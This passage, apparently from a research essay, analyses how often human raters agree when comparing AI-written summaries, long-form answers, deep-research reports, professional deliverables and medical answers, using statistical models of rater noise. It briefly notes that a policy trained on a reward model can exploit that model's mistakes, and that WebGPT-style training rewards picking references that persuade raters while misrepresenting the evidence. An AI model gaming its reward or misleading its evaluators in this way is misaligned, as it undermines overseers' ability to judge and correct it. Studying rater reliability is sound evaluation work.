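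Agreement between raters and the larger reward model fell less, by 7.4 points, but the standard error is only 2.4 points, so the fall is about 3 standard errors. Agreement with the smaller reward model fell by 10.1 points, or more than 4 standard errors. Chance is a poor explanation for either fall. However, both are weaker evidence about the raters, because agreement would also fall if the reward model got worse while the raters stayed the same. That is a real possibility here because the policy had trained against the larger reward model's scores, and such training can exploit a reward model's mistakes.

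In the appendix, individual raters, who judged many pairs of summaries, did not choose the longer one more often when both came from the feedback-trained model than when both came from the supervised model of the same size. Majorities of raters did, choosing the longer summary 80% of the time for the feedback-trained model and 55% for the supervised one. But the 80% figure is consistent with a sample of only 20 pairs, so it is weak evidence that raters rely more on length when summaries are better.

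Different cells in these tables also seem to draw on different pairs, so small differences between cells mean little. On the 1.3B model's summaries, raters matched researchers 77.7% of the time, more often than raters matched each other or researchers matched each other. If everyone had judged the same pairs and made independent errors, the agreement rate between raters and researchers would lie between the other two rates.

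### The confound of similar outputs

If the fall in agreement is real, the summaries may have become too good for the raters to judge reliably. Another possibility is that a policy trained on feedback writes summaries that are more alike, and the smaller differences in quality would lower agreement even if the raters had not reached the limit of their skill.

Thurstone's model shows how much shrinkage the data would require. Let the quality of a policy's outputs for one prompt follow a normal curve with standard deviation *t*, and let *s* again be the rater's noise. Two raters who judge a random pair of those outputs agree with probability

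½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ = *t*² / (*t*² + *s*²).

Agreement of 70.8% requires *t* to be about 1.25 times *s*, and agreement of 60.4% requires it to be about 0.69 times *s*. A 45% smaller spread in the quality of the policy's outputs would explain the whole fall in agreement, and so would an 80% increase in rater noise. Agreement rates alone aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

Feedback training tends to narrow a policy's range because it rewards whatever kind of output scores highest. The penalty for drifting from the starting point was partly meant to stop the policy settling into a single mode. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes a mild case from a later project, where the model came to favour summaries that opened by saying that some character "reflects". Ziegler and colleagues had already identified pairs of similar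 outputs as a cause of disagreement, even between people who understood the task in the same way.

Scores for single summaries support the same conclusion. The 6.7B supervised model got full marks on 20% of its summaries, compared with 45% for the feedback-trained one. If the scores of two summaries of the same post were unrelated, both would get full marks in about 20% of feedback-trained pairs and 4% of supervised pairs. These estimates are rough because the team collected the scores on summaries produced without random sampling.

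The two reward models don't tire or skim, but their agreement with each other also fell, from 78.8% to 71.4%, a drop of more than 3 standard errors. If the size of their errors didn't change, the formula implies that the spread in quality shrank by about a third. That shrinkage alone would lower the raters' agreement from 70.8% to about 63.5%, well within the uncertainty around the observed 60.4%. This estimate is crude because both reward models were trained on the same human verdicts and may share errors, and both may have become less reliable on the new policy's unusual outputs. Still, much of the fall in the raters' agreement could have happened without any change in the raters.

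The researchers agreed on about 65% of pairs from a feedback-trained policy, not clearly better than the hired raters' 60.4%. This is more evidence against a limit in skill that only the raters had. The researchers had designed the task and labelled many summaries themselves, so they should have done clearly better if a more skilled reader could see the difference. They could have had the same limit as the raters, but that is hard to believe when the summaries are under 48 tokens (roughly 35 words) and the source is a Reddit post.

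Summaries with similar wording can still differ noticeably in quality. Stiennon and colleagues had raters improve existing summaries with minimal edits, then showed both versions to other people without saying which was which. The two versions were nearly identical, but people preferred the edited one 84.1% of the time, a higher rate than any in the table. One edit changed a lost "friend" to a lost phone. At least one person had already noticed a flaw in each pair, so the test shows that raters can see small differences of that kind. It doesn't show that such differences remain in a strong policy's outputs. If the exercise were repeated on feedback-trained summaries and editors found little to improve, a narrow quality gap would be the better explanation, at least for flaws that people can see.

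Some disagreements fit neither explanation. A woman planning her wedding wrote that she was anxious about shopping for a dress without her mother, who had left when she was 14, and feared crying in front of her future mother-in-law. One summary said she had doubts about trying on dresses and about her bridal party, which covered more of the post but attributed to her a doubt she had not expressed. The other said only that she would turn into a "blubbering baby" and offend her mother-in-law, which was accurate but missed the larger point. Four raters chose the first and three the second. The instructions gave more weight to capturing the essence of a post than to accuracy, but said that there were no fixed rules for trading one against the other. The team picked this example to illustrate that trade-off. Both summaries came from supervised models, so raters were already disagreeing over criteria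 before the outputs became especially good.

### Summaries of whole books

A rater can check a summary of a novel only after reading the novel, which took people more than 12 hours on average in the study by Wu and colleagues. To avoid this, they had a model summarise short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. Raters judged each summary only against the text the model had received at that step. For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books published in 2020, wrote their own summaries, and then rated the models' summaries. The two readers agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of the models' summaries was better.

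That is higher than most of the Reddit figures, even though the text was much longer, but the conditions made agreement easier. The raters knew the books, and the summaries came from models of two sizes trained in three ways, so many of the summaries probably differed widely in quality. The summaries were also far from excellent. The best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7 only a little more than 5% of the time, and raters complained of actions credited to the wrong characters and of a summary of Barack Obama's memoir that never mentioned his presidency.

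Further down the hierarchy, agreement fell when raters found the input summaries less coherent. High quality can't explain this drop. Muddled input doesn't give raters enough information to tell what happened in the book, so a more skilled rater would do little better with it.

Raters who lack context can also agree confidently on a wrong verdict. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The model summarized this as a marriage proposal, but the rest of the chapter shows that it was an invitation to dance. Two raters comparing the summary with the passage alone could easily have agreed that the summary was accurate.

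### News summaries that rival human ones

By 2022, models had caught up with the human summaries in the standard news collections, but those summaries were a weaker standard than the name suggests. Researchers had often taken them from bullet points or opening sentences on news sites. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023), raters judged only 37% of the human summaries in one collection of BBC articles to be faithful to the article, compared with 97% of those by an instruction-following version of GPT-3.

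The raters in Stiennon and colleagues' study were probably right to prefer the first three sentences of an article to its official summary. The preference surprised the researchers, who looked at the 20 cases, out of 143, with the largest margins. The official summary left out a key point in 13 of them and contained information that was not in the article in 10.

To make the comparison fairer, Zhang and colleagues paid freelance writers to summarise 100 of the articles and asked raters to compare these summaries with the model's. Raters liked the two equally overall, but they often disagreed about individual pairs. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07 for overall preference and 0.32 for which summary was more informative. If the two verdicts are equally common, those values mean that two raters agree about 54% and 66% of the time.

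The two summaries usually looked quite different, because the freelancers paraphrased much more than the model, which tended to stitch together copied phrases, so near-identical outputs can't explain this result. Each rater also had a stable preference for one source or the other, so they weren't simply guessing. These preferences differed from person to person, as they would if the raters used different criteria. They averaged out to "no preference", and a reward model with a single score for everyone would have learned little from them. Alpha was higher for informativeness, perhaps because the narrower question left less room for taste.

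A majority vote can also hide disagreement among raters when one system wins. In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (2022), raters named the best and worst of three systems' summaries and could name more than one. By majority vote, they clearly preferred GPT-3 on both CNN and BBC articles. The majority vote on each article shows which system most raters liked, but it leaves out the minority, so it can't show whether the same raters were outvoted each time.

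Agreement also depends on who the raters are. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) shows that on SummEval, an older set of rated news summaries, experts' rankings of systems for relevance matched each other much better than crowd workers' rankings did. If tiny quality gaps had been the main cause of disagreement, the experts should have disagreed too. But these rankings are of whole systems, averaged over many summaries, and experts with similar training may share a standard that other readers don't.

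### Agreement on stronger models' summaries

Recent studies often report much higher agreement, even though the models are better. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had three crowd workers rate and rank six summaries of each source, one by a human and five by models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Alpha was at least 0.7, far above the 0.07 for GPT-3 and the freelancers.

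The two results are compatible because the comparisons were different. In the newer study, raters ranked the human summary above each model's 66% to 90% of the time, so many of the rankings contained at least one wide gap between summaries. Raters also scored informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness separately, which may have led them to rank by the same criteria. And the researchers used alpha to monitor quality, so 0.7 may have been a standard the raters had to meet as much as a finding about them.

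The raters' verdicts have some independent support. Four automatic methods that break a summary into claims and check them against outside sources also scored the human summaries higher, by 0.04 to 0.13 on average. The five models, when judging each other's work, preferred the human summaries too, although a shared taste for model-like prose would have favored the models' summaries. On coherence, however, the crowd workers scored GPT-5.4 and Claude above the humans, so a developer who asked only which summary read better would have reached a different conclusion from one who asked which was more faithful.

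Developers most need to know how well raters can tell one strong model's summary from another's, and an alpha computed over all six candidates doesn't isolate that. Those pairs are probably the hard ones, because the models' ranking changed from one collection to the next. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues also found that the five models write alike, using a less varied vocabulary and simpler sentences than the humans and following the order of the source more closely. Similar outputs may therefore be a confound even when the two summaries come from different companies' models.

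Selecting the raters can raise agreement further. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.784 for three graduate students who compared a model's first summary with its revision after evaluating its own work. The students had to reach a kappa above 0.70 on practice items before starting, and one item in ten was an attention check with an obvious answer. These are sensible precautions against careless rating, but the practice threshold also favours raters who already agree, and the attention checks raised alpha if they were included in it.

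The size of disagreements can be more informative than their number. In *LOOMSUM* (2026), three people scored summaries of documents that mix text and tables. On the criterion with the highest agreement, all three gave the same score 74.8% of the time and came within one point of each other 80.6% of the time. When they differed, then, they differed by two points or more in about three cases out of four. Raters who wavered between neighbouring scores would mostly have differed by one point, so these gaps look more like one person noticing an error that the others missed, or reading the criterion differently.

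*Real-World Summarization* (2025) had two groups of people mark the errors in the same summaries. The groups marked similar numbers of passages (176 and 154 in one comparison, 144 and 161 in another), but mostly different ones. Their overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, was between 0.28 and 0.34 under a loose definition of a match and between 0.10 and 0.20 under a strict one. Either each group missed many of the real errors, or many of the passages they marked were not errors.

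## Repeated ratings of long-form answers

Raters can check a summary against its source, but they have no such text for an open question, such as why people go bald on top of the head but not at the sides. They have to rely on what they know, look things up, or trust the references that come with an answer. Omissions are especially hard to catch. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2023), an expert compared two answers to the baldness question and preferred the one that covered hormones and sun exposure over one that gave a single theory. The expert added that both had left out genetics, an omission that a rater who didn't know about genetics would have had no way to notice.

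Errors in a long answer are also scattered, so two careful raters may each catch some and miss others. Suppose a rater notices each error with probability one half, prefers the answer in which they noticed fewer, and calls a tie if the counts are equal:

| Errors in the better answer | Errors in the worse answer | Rater picks the better one | Rater calls a tie | Rater picks the worse one | Two raters give the same verdict | Two raters pick opposite winners |
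|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 69% | 25% | 6% | 54% | 9% |
| 5 | 7 | 61% | 19% | 19% | 45% | 24% |

In the top row, the worse answer has three times as many errors, yet two raters give the same verdict only a little more than half the time. In most of their disagreements, one rater picks a winner and the other calls a tie. In the bottom row, the difference is still two errors, but both answers contain more errors, as longer answers might. Raters contradict each other much more often there, although they are no less careful.

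An answer that covers more is usually longer and harder to follow. Xu and colleagues' experts preferred the longer answer in 68% of pairs, but in earlier comparisons between human and model answers, raters found the shorter one more coherent 62% of the time. Summaries involve the same trade-off, but a length limit usually keeps it small.

### Early studies with non-experts

Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, built a system that looked up Wikipedia passages and then answered questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. To test whether the passages helped, they replaced them with random ones and asked volunteers, mostly computer science graduate students, to choose between the two versions' answers. At one sampling setting, 40% of votes went to the answers written with relevant passages,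 33% to those written with random ones, and 27% to a tie. At a more varied setting, the answers written with random passages got more votes, 37% to 31%.

In interviews, the volunteers said they often didn't know the topic well enough to judge correctness, and that paragraph-length answers took a lot of concentration, especially when an answer was partly right and then contradicted or repeated itself. Krishna and colleagues concluded that the usual methods of human evaluation are unreliable for this task. The interviews support this conclusion more than the votes do. Other measurements showed that the system hardly used its passages, so perfect raters would also have split about evenly. The same volunteers preferred human-written answers to the system's by 68% to 14%, so they could detect a large difference in quality. Each pair got only one verdict, so the study could not measure how often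 raters agreed.

Later that year, OpenAI's *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) described versions of GPT-3 trained to search the web and answer the same kind of question with quoted references. Raters judged whether a trustworthy reference or common knowledge supported each claim, which the researchers expected to be easier and less noisy than judging whether the claim was true. Two raters agreed 73% of the time, and a researcher and a rater 74%, counting half an agreement when one person preferred an answer and the other called a tie.

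That scoring rule raises the chance level above 50%. About 26% of OpenAI's released comparisons between model answers were ties. Raters who produced ties at that rate but otherwise guessed would score about 53%, so 73% corresponds to a chance-corrected agreement of about 0.42. Raters of Reddit summaries in the 2020 study by Stiennon and colleagues agreed 72% of the time with no ties, a kappa of 0.44. So raters who had references to check agreed about as much on paragraph-length answers as other raters did on short summaries. However, the pairs came from models of several sizes and training methods, so many may have differed widely in quality.

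References can also lead raters to make the same errors. Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure rewards a model for choosing references that raters will find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. They also found that raters struggled to spot subtle fabrications.

### Experts with different reasons

Xu and colleagues thought that non-experts could not judge long-form answers properly, with or without references, so they hired 13 people with at least a bachelor's degree in one of seven fields. They collected 260 verdicts, each with a written justification, on 140 pairs of answers. In 75 pairs, one answer came from a version of GPT-3 and the other from a Reddit user. In the remaining 65, both answers came from Reddit, and one had more upvotes. The experts had to pick the better answer, though they could mark the choice as difficult.

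Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa that allows more than two raters, was 0.40 in economics, 0.50 in physics, 0.52 in biology and 0.65 in history. Xu and colleagues reported overall agreement of about 80%. The other three fields had only one expert each, so the repeated ratings cover only 80 pairs, 20 in each of these four fields. With two raters and 20 pairs, the standard error of kappa is about 0.2, which is too large to conclude that historians agree more than economists. Agreement was higher when humans wrote both answers than when a model wrote one.

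The justifications show how two competent people can disagree. One question asked how a loudspeaker can vibrate at several frequencies at once, and one of the answers compared sound to colliding ocean waves. One physicist rejected that answer because ocean waves are transverse and sound waves are longitudinal, while another chose it because the image made the idea easy to grasp. Both reasons were defensible, and more expertise might not have settled the disagreement. Raters can also agree for different reasons. Two biologists preferred the same answer about how sperm cells form, one because it gave a clearer example of a point that both answers made "almost word for word", and the other because the rival answer lacked detail.

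Xu and colleagues also coded 50 of their experts' justifications and 50 from the *WebGPT* raters. The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the *WebGPT* raters 20 times. Completeness decided 12 of the experts' verdicts and 6 of the *WebGPT* raters'. The *WebGPT* raters relied more on conciseness and specific detail, which a person can judge without knowing the subject. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor in both groups. The comparison is rough because the two groups judged different questions, and the experts had instructions to write about accuracy and completeness where relevant.

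Xu and colleagues argue from this that disagreement between experts doesn't mean one of them judged badly, and that asking for a single overall preference is futile. The first point is right for the loudspeaker question but doesn't necessarily hold for every pair of answers, because a rater who has to write a paragraph will give a reason even for a choice that was nearly random.

### Reports by deep-research systems

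By 2025, several companies offered deep-research systems, which search for sources, read them and write a report with citations. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, studied how well people agree about such reports. Their employer, the Allen Institute for AI, had built two of the six systems they compared, both versions of ScholarQA. The others were OpenAI's Deep Research, Perplexity, Elicit and Storm. Five experts, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree, read reports on 200 computer science questions from real users, three at a time, and gave them gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Each set of three reports contains three pairs, so the study covers 600 pairs, each judged by two experts.

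The experts gave the same verdict on 55.0% of pairs. Hwang and colleagues report that this rises to 82.9% with half credit for pairs where only one expert declared a tie, but half credit could raise it to at most 77.5%, even if all the remaining pairs were of this kind. The 82.9% figure does make sense if these pairs received full credit. In that case, only one expert declared a tie on 27.9% of pairs, and the experts chose opposite winners on 17.1%. Half credit would then give about 69%, not far below the 73% that Nakano and colleagues reported under the same rule. Much of the apparent difference between the two studies therefore comes from how they count ties.

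For a further test, the experts also scored each report for relevance, coverage and the quality of its citations. An AI judge based on Gemini 2.5 Flash had scored the same reports on the same qualities. Four near-experts each chose five questions in or near their field from the benchmark. In a separate round, all five experts acted as deep experts by writing five questions each on a topic they knew intimately, ideally from their own research. The table shows how often the judge and the expert agreed on a pair:

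| What the AI judge and the expert compared | Near-experts (60 pairs) | Deep experts (75 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's average score and expert's overall preference | 65.0% | 57.3% |
| Relevance | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Coverage of the expected points | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Whether the citations support the claims attached to them | 50.0% | 50.7% |
| Whether each claim has full support | 63.3% | 53.3% |

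Hwang and colleagues conclude that the AI judge resembles a near-expert more than a deep expert. The rank correlations support this conclusion more consistently than the percentages do. For overall preference, the judge's correlation was 0.50 with near-experts and 0.25 with deep experts, and it was also higher with near-experts on each of the four specific qualities.

The evidence is still thin, because the gap of 7.7 points in overall agreement has a standard error of about 8.4, even if the three pairs from each question count as independent. The two groups also judged different questions, one system was replaced between the rounds, and the fifth expert took part only in the second round. A larger problem is that each expert worked alone in both rounds. Two deep experts should agree with each other more than with the judge if they see flaws that everyone else misses, but not if they simply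 have stronger personal views. Telling these explanations apart would require a second deep expert on each question.

In a follow-up, the experts reviewed 151 cases where they and the judge had disagreed about whether a passage was relevant, and often saw the judge's reasons. They defended their original verdict in only 15% to 17% of cases, whichever round the case came from. Near-experts more often switched to the judge's view, while deep experts more often called the difference subjective. A near-expert who switches may have learned something or may just be deferring to the judge, and we could tell which only if the correct answer were known.

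### Why agreement differs between benchmarks

Hwang and colleagues list the agreement that other benchmarks report for pairwise preferences. The list includes two 2025 benchmarks for general research questions, *DeepResearch Bench* (Du and colleagues) and *DeepResearchGym* (Coelho and colleagues), and *OpenScholar* (2024), in which experts compared answers to questions about scientific literature. The highest percentage comes from *ResearchQA* (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025), for which 31 annotators, nearly all doctoral students, assessed questions and answers in eight fields.

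| Benchmark | Systems compared | Source of the questions | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues | 6 | Real users | 55.0% |
| *OpenScholar* | 3 | Written by experts | 68% |
| *DeepResearch Bench* | 4 | Selected by experts | 68.4% |
| Yifei and colleagues | 2 or 3 | Written by a model from survey articles | 84% |
| *DeepResearchGym* | 7 | Real users | kappa of 0.87 |

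Among benchmarks that report agreement as a percentage, agreement mostly falls as the number of systems rises. *DeepResearchGym* is an exception, with both the most systems and the highest agreement. Its kappa of 0.87 requires a raw agreement rate of at least 87%. The number of systems should affect agreement only through the pairs it adds, which may be close or far apart in quality.

Hwang and colleagues tested whether agreement depends on how close the answers are in quality by comparing subsets of the systems. The experts agreed on 55.3% of pairs from the two best systems and 73.1% of pairs from the best and worst systems. The systems were chosen using the same experts' rankings, so the result is partly circular, but the AI judge also ranked the same systems first and last. If every combination of systems came up equally often, each percentage is based on about 40 pairs, and the difference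 is about 1.7 standard errors.

Closeness cannot be the whole explanation even within this study, because agreement over all six systems was 55.0%, slightly lower than for the two best. The full set includes many pairs that are further apart, so agreement should have been well above the figure for the two best if closeness were the only cause. Elicit may be part of the reason. Agreement was 57.0% without it, which implies about 51% on the pairs that included it. The researchers had put all reports into one format, and they suspect that this made Elicit's harder to read.

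The other studies differ in ways unrelated to how close the compared answers were. The experts in *OpenScholar* always compared a model's answer with a human-written one. Merging ties raised their agreement only from 68% to 70%. If merging ties is the same as giving them full credit, as Hwang and colleagues did, the *OpenScholar* experts picked opposite winners on about 30% of pairs, against 17.1% for the deep-research reports. The deep-research study would then have had fewer outright contradictions, despite its lower headline agreement.

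The 84% in *ResearchQA* is also hard to attribute to a wide gap between the systems. The two named in the paper's text were built the same way on GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and nothing in the set-up suggests that one was much better. However, Yifei and colleagues had a model remove questions on which good answers could vary a lot, so that experts would be likely to give similar ratings. The annotators also scored each answer against a list of about eight specific points. Both steps leave less room for experts to apply their own criteria.

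### Disagreement over ties in medical answers

*A Benchmark for Long-Form Medical Question Answering* (Hosseini, Sin and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar idea by replacing the overall preference with six narrower questions, such as which answer was more correct, more helpful or more likely to cause harm. Three doctors, specialists in radiology and pathology, compared the answers, and two of them rated each batch of 100 questions from the public. They could choose either answer, a tie (equally good) or neither (equally bad). Despite the paper's title, the prompt asked models for at most three sentences.

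The table gives the observed agreement, the agreement expected by chance, and the kappa calculated from the two. Matching each model to a batch assumes that the batches are in the order in which the paper discusses the models.

| Models compared | Correctness: agreement (chance) | Kappa | Helpfulness: agreement (chance) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpaCare-13B and BioMistral-7B | 45% (25%) | 0.27 | 47% (27%) | 0.27 |
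| AlpaCare-13B and GPT-4 | 36% (31%) | 0.07 | 42% (33%) | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o | 37% (30%) | 0.10 | 23% (19%) | 0.05 |
| Meditron3-70B and Llama 3.1 70B | 49% (42%) | 0.12 | 20% (19%) | 0.01 |

Agreement on helpfulness falls as the models get stronger, which small gaps or a skill ceiling could explain. But agreement on correctness drops between the first two batches, when GPT-4 replaced a much weaker model. GPT-4 beat AlpaCare on every criterion, so the gap between them should have been easier to see.

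A better explanation is that the doctors used the tie option differently. Across all batches and criteria, they disagreed on 1,239 of 2,400 verdicts. In two thirds of these cases, one doctor picked a winner and the other called a tie, while they picked opposite winners in only one case in nine. Chance agreement cannot be lower than 25% if two people use four options in the same proportions. It was 19% for helpfulness in the last two batches, so the doctors must have used the options in different proportions. In the third batch, 196 disagreements were between a tie and a vote for one response, and only 24 were between a tie and a vote for the other. If the labels stand for models and not for positions on the screen, one doctor usually favored the same model and the other usually thought the difference too small to count.

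In Thurstone's model, this adds a threshold to the gap and the noise. The threshold is how large a difference a rater must perceive before naming a winner. Two doctors with the same perceptions but different thresholds will often disagree, even though neither thinks the other has the order wrong. Since only two doctors judged each batch, one cautious doctor could account for most of the fall in agreement.

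### Answers with a reference to check against

*LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2024) gave annotators a reference answer to check responses against, much as raters of summaries have the source text. It collected 1,618 questions in English and Chinese, each with a reference answer from an examination or the top of a Reddit thread. Experts discarded references that missed key points. For each of 7,323 comparisons, two annotators listed the important information in the reference, checked which response contained more of it, and picked a winner or called a tie. Cohen's kappa was about 0.65.

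That equals the highest value from Xu and colleagues' experts, who had no references but also had no tie option to disagree about. A reference probably raises agreement, because annotators can look for particular points instead of making a broad judgement. But Fan and colleagues also let annotators start only once they had reached 90% consistency on 35 practice items, which would raise kappa by itself. Annotators who judge overlap with a reference can also agree and still be wrong if the reference is flawed. If the top Reddit answer about baldness omits genetics and the experts who reviewed it let that pass, every annotator will give a response no credit for mentioning genetics.

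### Testing the explanations

None of these studies asked the same rater to judge the same pair twice, so the evidence for each explanation is indirect.

If small gaps in quality explain the disagreement, agreement should rise when the systems are further apart. The comparison of the best and worst deep-research systems suggests that it does, but the medical answers do not. The frequent ties are ambiguous evidence for small gaps. Raters would call many ties if the answers were nearly equal, but in the model of scattered errors, disagreements over ties outnumber opposite choices by about four to one even when one answer has three times as many errors as the other.

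If raters apply different criteria, experts should disagree among themselves, and agreement should rise when everyone has the same checklist. The justifications from Xu and colleagues' experts fit the first prediction, as do the deep-research data, where one expert's medals followed their own scores for relevance and coverage, while another's depended more on whether citations supported each claim. These patterns come from at most 30 pairs per expert, so some of the variation is probably chance. *ResearchQA* and *LFQA-E* fit the second prediction, but the medical benchmark does not. Two doctors who answered the same narrow question about correctness there agreed little more than expected by chance. Giving raters the same criterion may not be enough if they still have to decide for themselves what meets it and how big a difference matters.

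A skill ceiling is the hardest explanation to test here because it concerns accuracy, and the overall preferences have no answer key. Experts notice errors and omissions that other raters are unlikely to see, which shows a ceiling for non-experts but is little evidence of whether the experts had reached their own. Radiologists and pathologists who answer general health questions may be closer to near-experts than to deep experts, which could explain part of their low agreement.

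The choice of models also limits what the higher figures can show. Fan and colleagues generated their model answers with GPT-3.5 and the small Llama 3 8B because they expected annotators to find answers from stronger models, such as GPT-4o, too hard to tell apart. Their kappa of 0.65 therefore applies to answers chosen partly because they were expected to be easier to tell apart.

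## Practitioners grading medical answers and professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared seven leading models of 2025 with experienced professionals and had other members of the same profession judge the results. If raters disagree mainly because they lack expertise, these raters should have disagreed little.

### Work from 44 occupations

GDPval is OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from jobs such as nursing, law, engineering and journalism. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied each task and a finished deliverable, such as a slide deck or a spreadsheet. The 220 tasks behind the main results took nearly seven hours of work on average. Raters saw the request and any reference files, and ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables. OpenAI collected three attempts at each task from every model and three ratings of every attempt. Claude Opus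 4.1 did best, beating or tying the professional 47.6% of the time.

To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues scored a verdict as 1 if the rater preferred the model's work, 0 if the rater preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two raters with verdicts *H*₁ and *H*₂,

agreement = average of (1 − |*H*₁ − *H*₂|).

Matching verdicts score 1, opposite verdicts score 0, and pairs where only one rater calls a tie score 0.5, as in Nakano and colleagues' study. This benefits cautious raters, since someone who called every pair a tie would score at least 50% against any other rater. With three raters, the score is the average over the three pairings. A two-to-one split between opposite verdicts therefore scores one third, and so does a split between a win, a tie and a loss, even though no two raters agree.

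The raters agreed 70.8% of the time, compared with 73% for Nakano and colleagues' contractors under the same rule. The tasks differ too much to compare the groups fairly, but professionals who spent over an hour on a typical comparison did not agree more often than contractors who read a few paragraphs.

Raters probably disagreed partly because they used different criteria. They often considered style and layout as well as correctness. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy, so a rater who cares most about a clean slide and one who cares most about the calculations could reasonably prefer different outputs.

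Few of the models' failures were subtle. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they had not followed instructions, and GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. Black squares appeared in more than half of GPT-5's PDFs until OpenAI prompted it to check its pages as images. That prompt, which also included other checks, raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. Flaws like these are easy for raters to judge, and developers tend to fix them first.

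The raters may also have guessed which deliverable came from a model. OpenAI removed model names from files but did not change the style, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. If they did guess, any prejudice the raters shared for or against AI work would have biased their grades in the same direction.

### Agreement without looking at the work

Agreement was highest for the weakest models. Patwardhan and colleagues give two reasons: weak models' work is easier to tell from a professional's, and raters are less likely to prefer it. The second reason would raise agreement even among raters who never opened the files, through the base-rate effect. If a model wins a share *w* of its comparisons, and two raters pick winners at that rate without regard to the item, they agree with probability

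*w*² + (1 − *w*)².

The table applies this to the win rates of four OpenAI models, ignoring ties. The last column uses Thurstone's model to show what would happen if the raters' skill never changed. It assumes that rater noise and the spread of quality gaps across tasks are the same for every model, and sets them so that two raters would agree on 70.8% of items at an even split.

| Model | Win rate against the professional | Agreement if raters ignore the item | Agreement if raters' skill stays the same |
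|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 78% | 86% |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 59% | 75% |
| o3 | 35.2% | 54% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 52% | 72% |

Agreement could therefore fall by 14 points between GPT-4o and GPT-5 even if raters judged both models' work equally well. An agreement rate of 75% would be a good result on GPT-5's work, but on GPT-4o's work two people could beat it by each guessing "human" seven times in eight. A study would have to find agreement falling faster than the last column does to show that raters judge strong models less well.

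A chance-corrected statistic would help. Kappa and Krippendorff's alpha both have versions for ordered scores, which treat a win and a tie as a smaller disagreement than a win and a loss. These versions address the concern of Patwardhan and colleagues, who consider the two statistics less suitable because the study's three verdicts have an order.

Correcting for chance also widens the gap between people and OpenAI's automated grader, a version of GPT-5. The grader agreed with human raters 65.7% of the time, about 5 points less than humans agreed with each other. If chance agreement is 50%, the humans were 20.8 points above chance and the grader was 15.7 points above it, so the grader achieved about three quarters of the humans' agreement beyond chance. If chance agreement is higher than 50%, that share is smaller.

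### Second opinions on GPT-5's losses

OpenAI also showed other experts a set of GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the professional's work. The experts most often called the model's work acceptable but weaker than the human's. They called it bad in about 29% of ratings, including 3% in which they called it catastrophic. In another 23%, they called it better than the human's work, contradicting the original rater.

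Patwardhan and colleagues say that the 23% roughly matches the level of agreement between raters. It is consistent with 70.8% agreement, or 29% disagreement, because the 23% counts only losses. If GPT-5 lost 61% of comparisons and a second rater would reverse 23% of those losses, then on 14% of all pairs the first rater would pick the human and the second would pick the model. The opposite order must be just as common, because it doesn't matter which rater goes first. Two raters would then disagree on 28% of pairs and agree on 72%.

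The same arithmetic suggests that many of GPT-5's wins are unreliable. If a second rater would reverse a GPT-5 win on 14% of all pairs, and GPT-5 won 39% of pairs, that rater would reverse 36% of its wins. A model that usually loses will have less reliable wins than losses, so a developer who collected the outputs that had "beaten an expert" would collect many that the next expert would reject.

The second ratings show that the experts were responding to something in the work, since raters who ignored it would have preferred the model 39% of the time, not 23%. But 23% may be too low, because the experts could tell from the wording of that option that a colleague had preferred the human's deliverable, and some may have been reluctant to disagree.

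### Pass or fail in medicine

Raters can judge each output against a fixed requirement instead of comparing outputs. In HealthBench, a 2025 medical benchmark from OpenAI, a physician reads a conversation, a model's answer and one criterion, then records whether the answer meets the criterion. The criteria cover matters such as emergency referrals and whether the model should have asked for more information.

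Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. The judgements cover 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion, and nearly all cases have exactly two judgements. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. The physicians judged the criterion met 77.0% of the time, so two physicians answering at random at that rate would disagree on 35% of cases. If every case counts as a pair, this gives a kappa of about 0.36.

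Differences in physicians' overall leniency explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Differences between criteria explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% was specific to the case. Dropping the votes of seven outlying physicians changed the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. One cautious doctor could have lowered agreement in Hosseini, Sin and colleagues' study, but that can't explain the disagreement here, because the 186 physicians were about equally lenient.

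Borgohain and Mariathas also did not find that judging within one's own specialty affected disagreement. They had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had received, so they could easily have missed a real effect. Still, their results don't suggest that narrower expertise would settle many of the disputes.

Missing information had a clearer effect. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some of the prompts by the kind of uncertainty they involved:

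| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases on which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 13.4% |
| Missing context or unclear phrasing | 28.0% |

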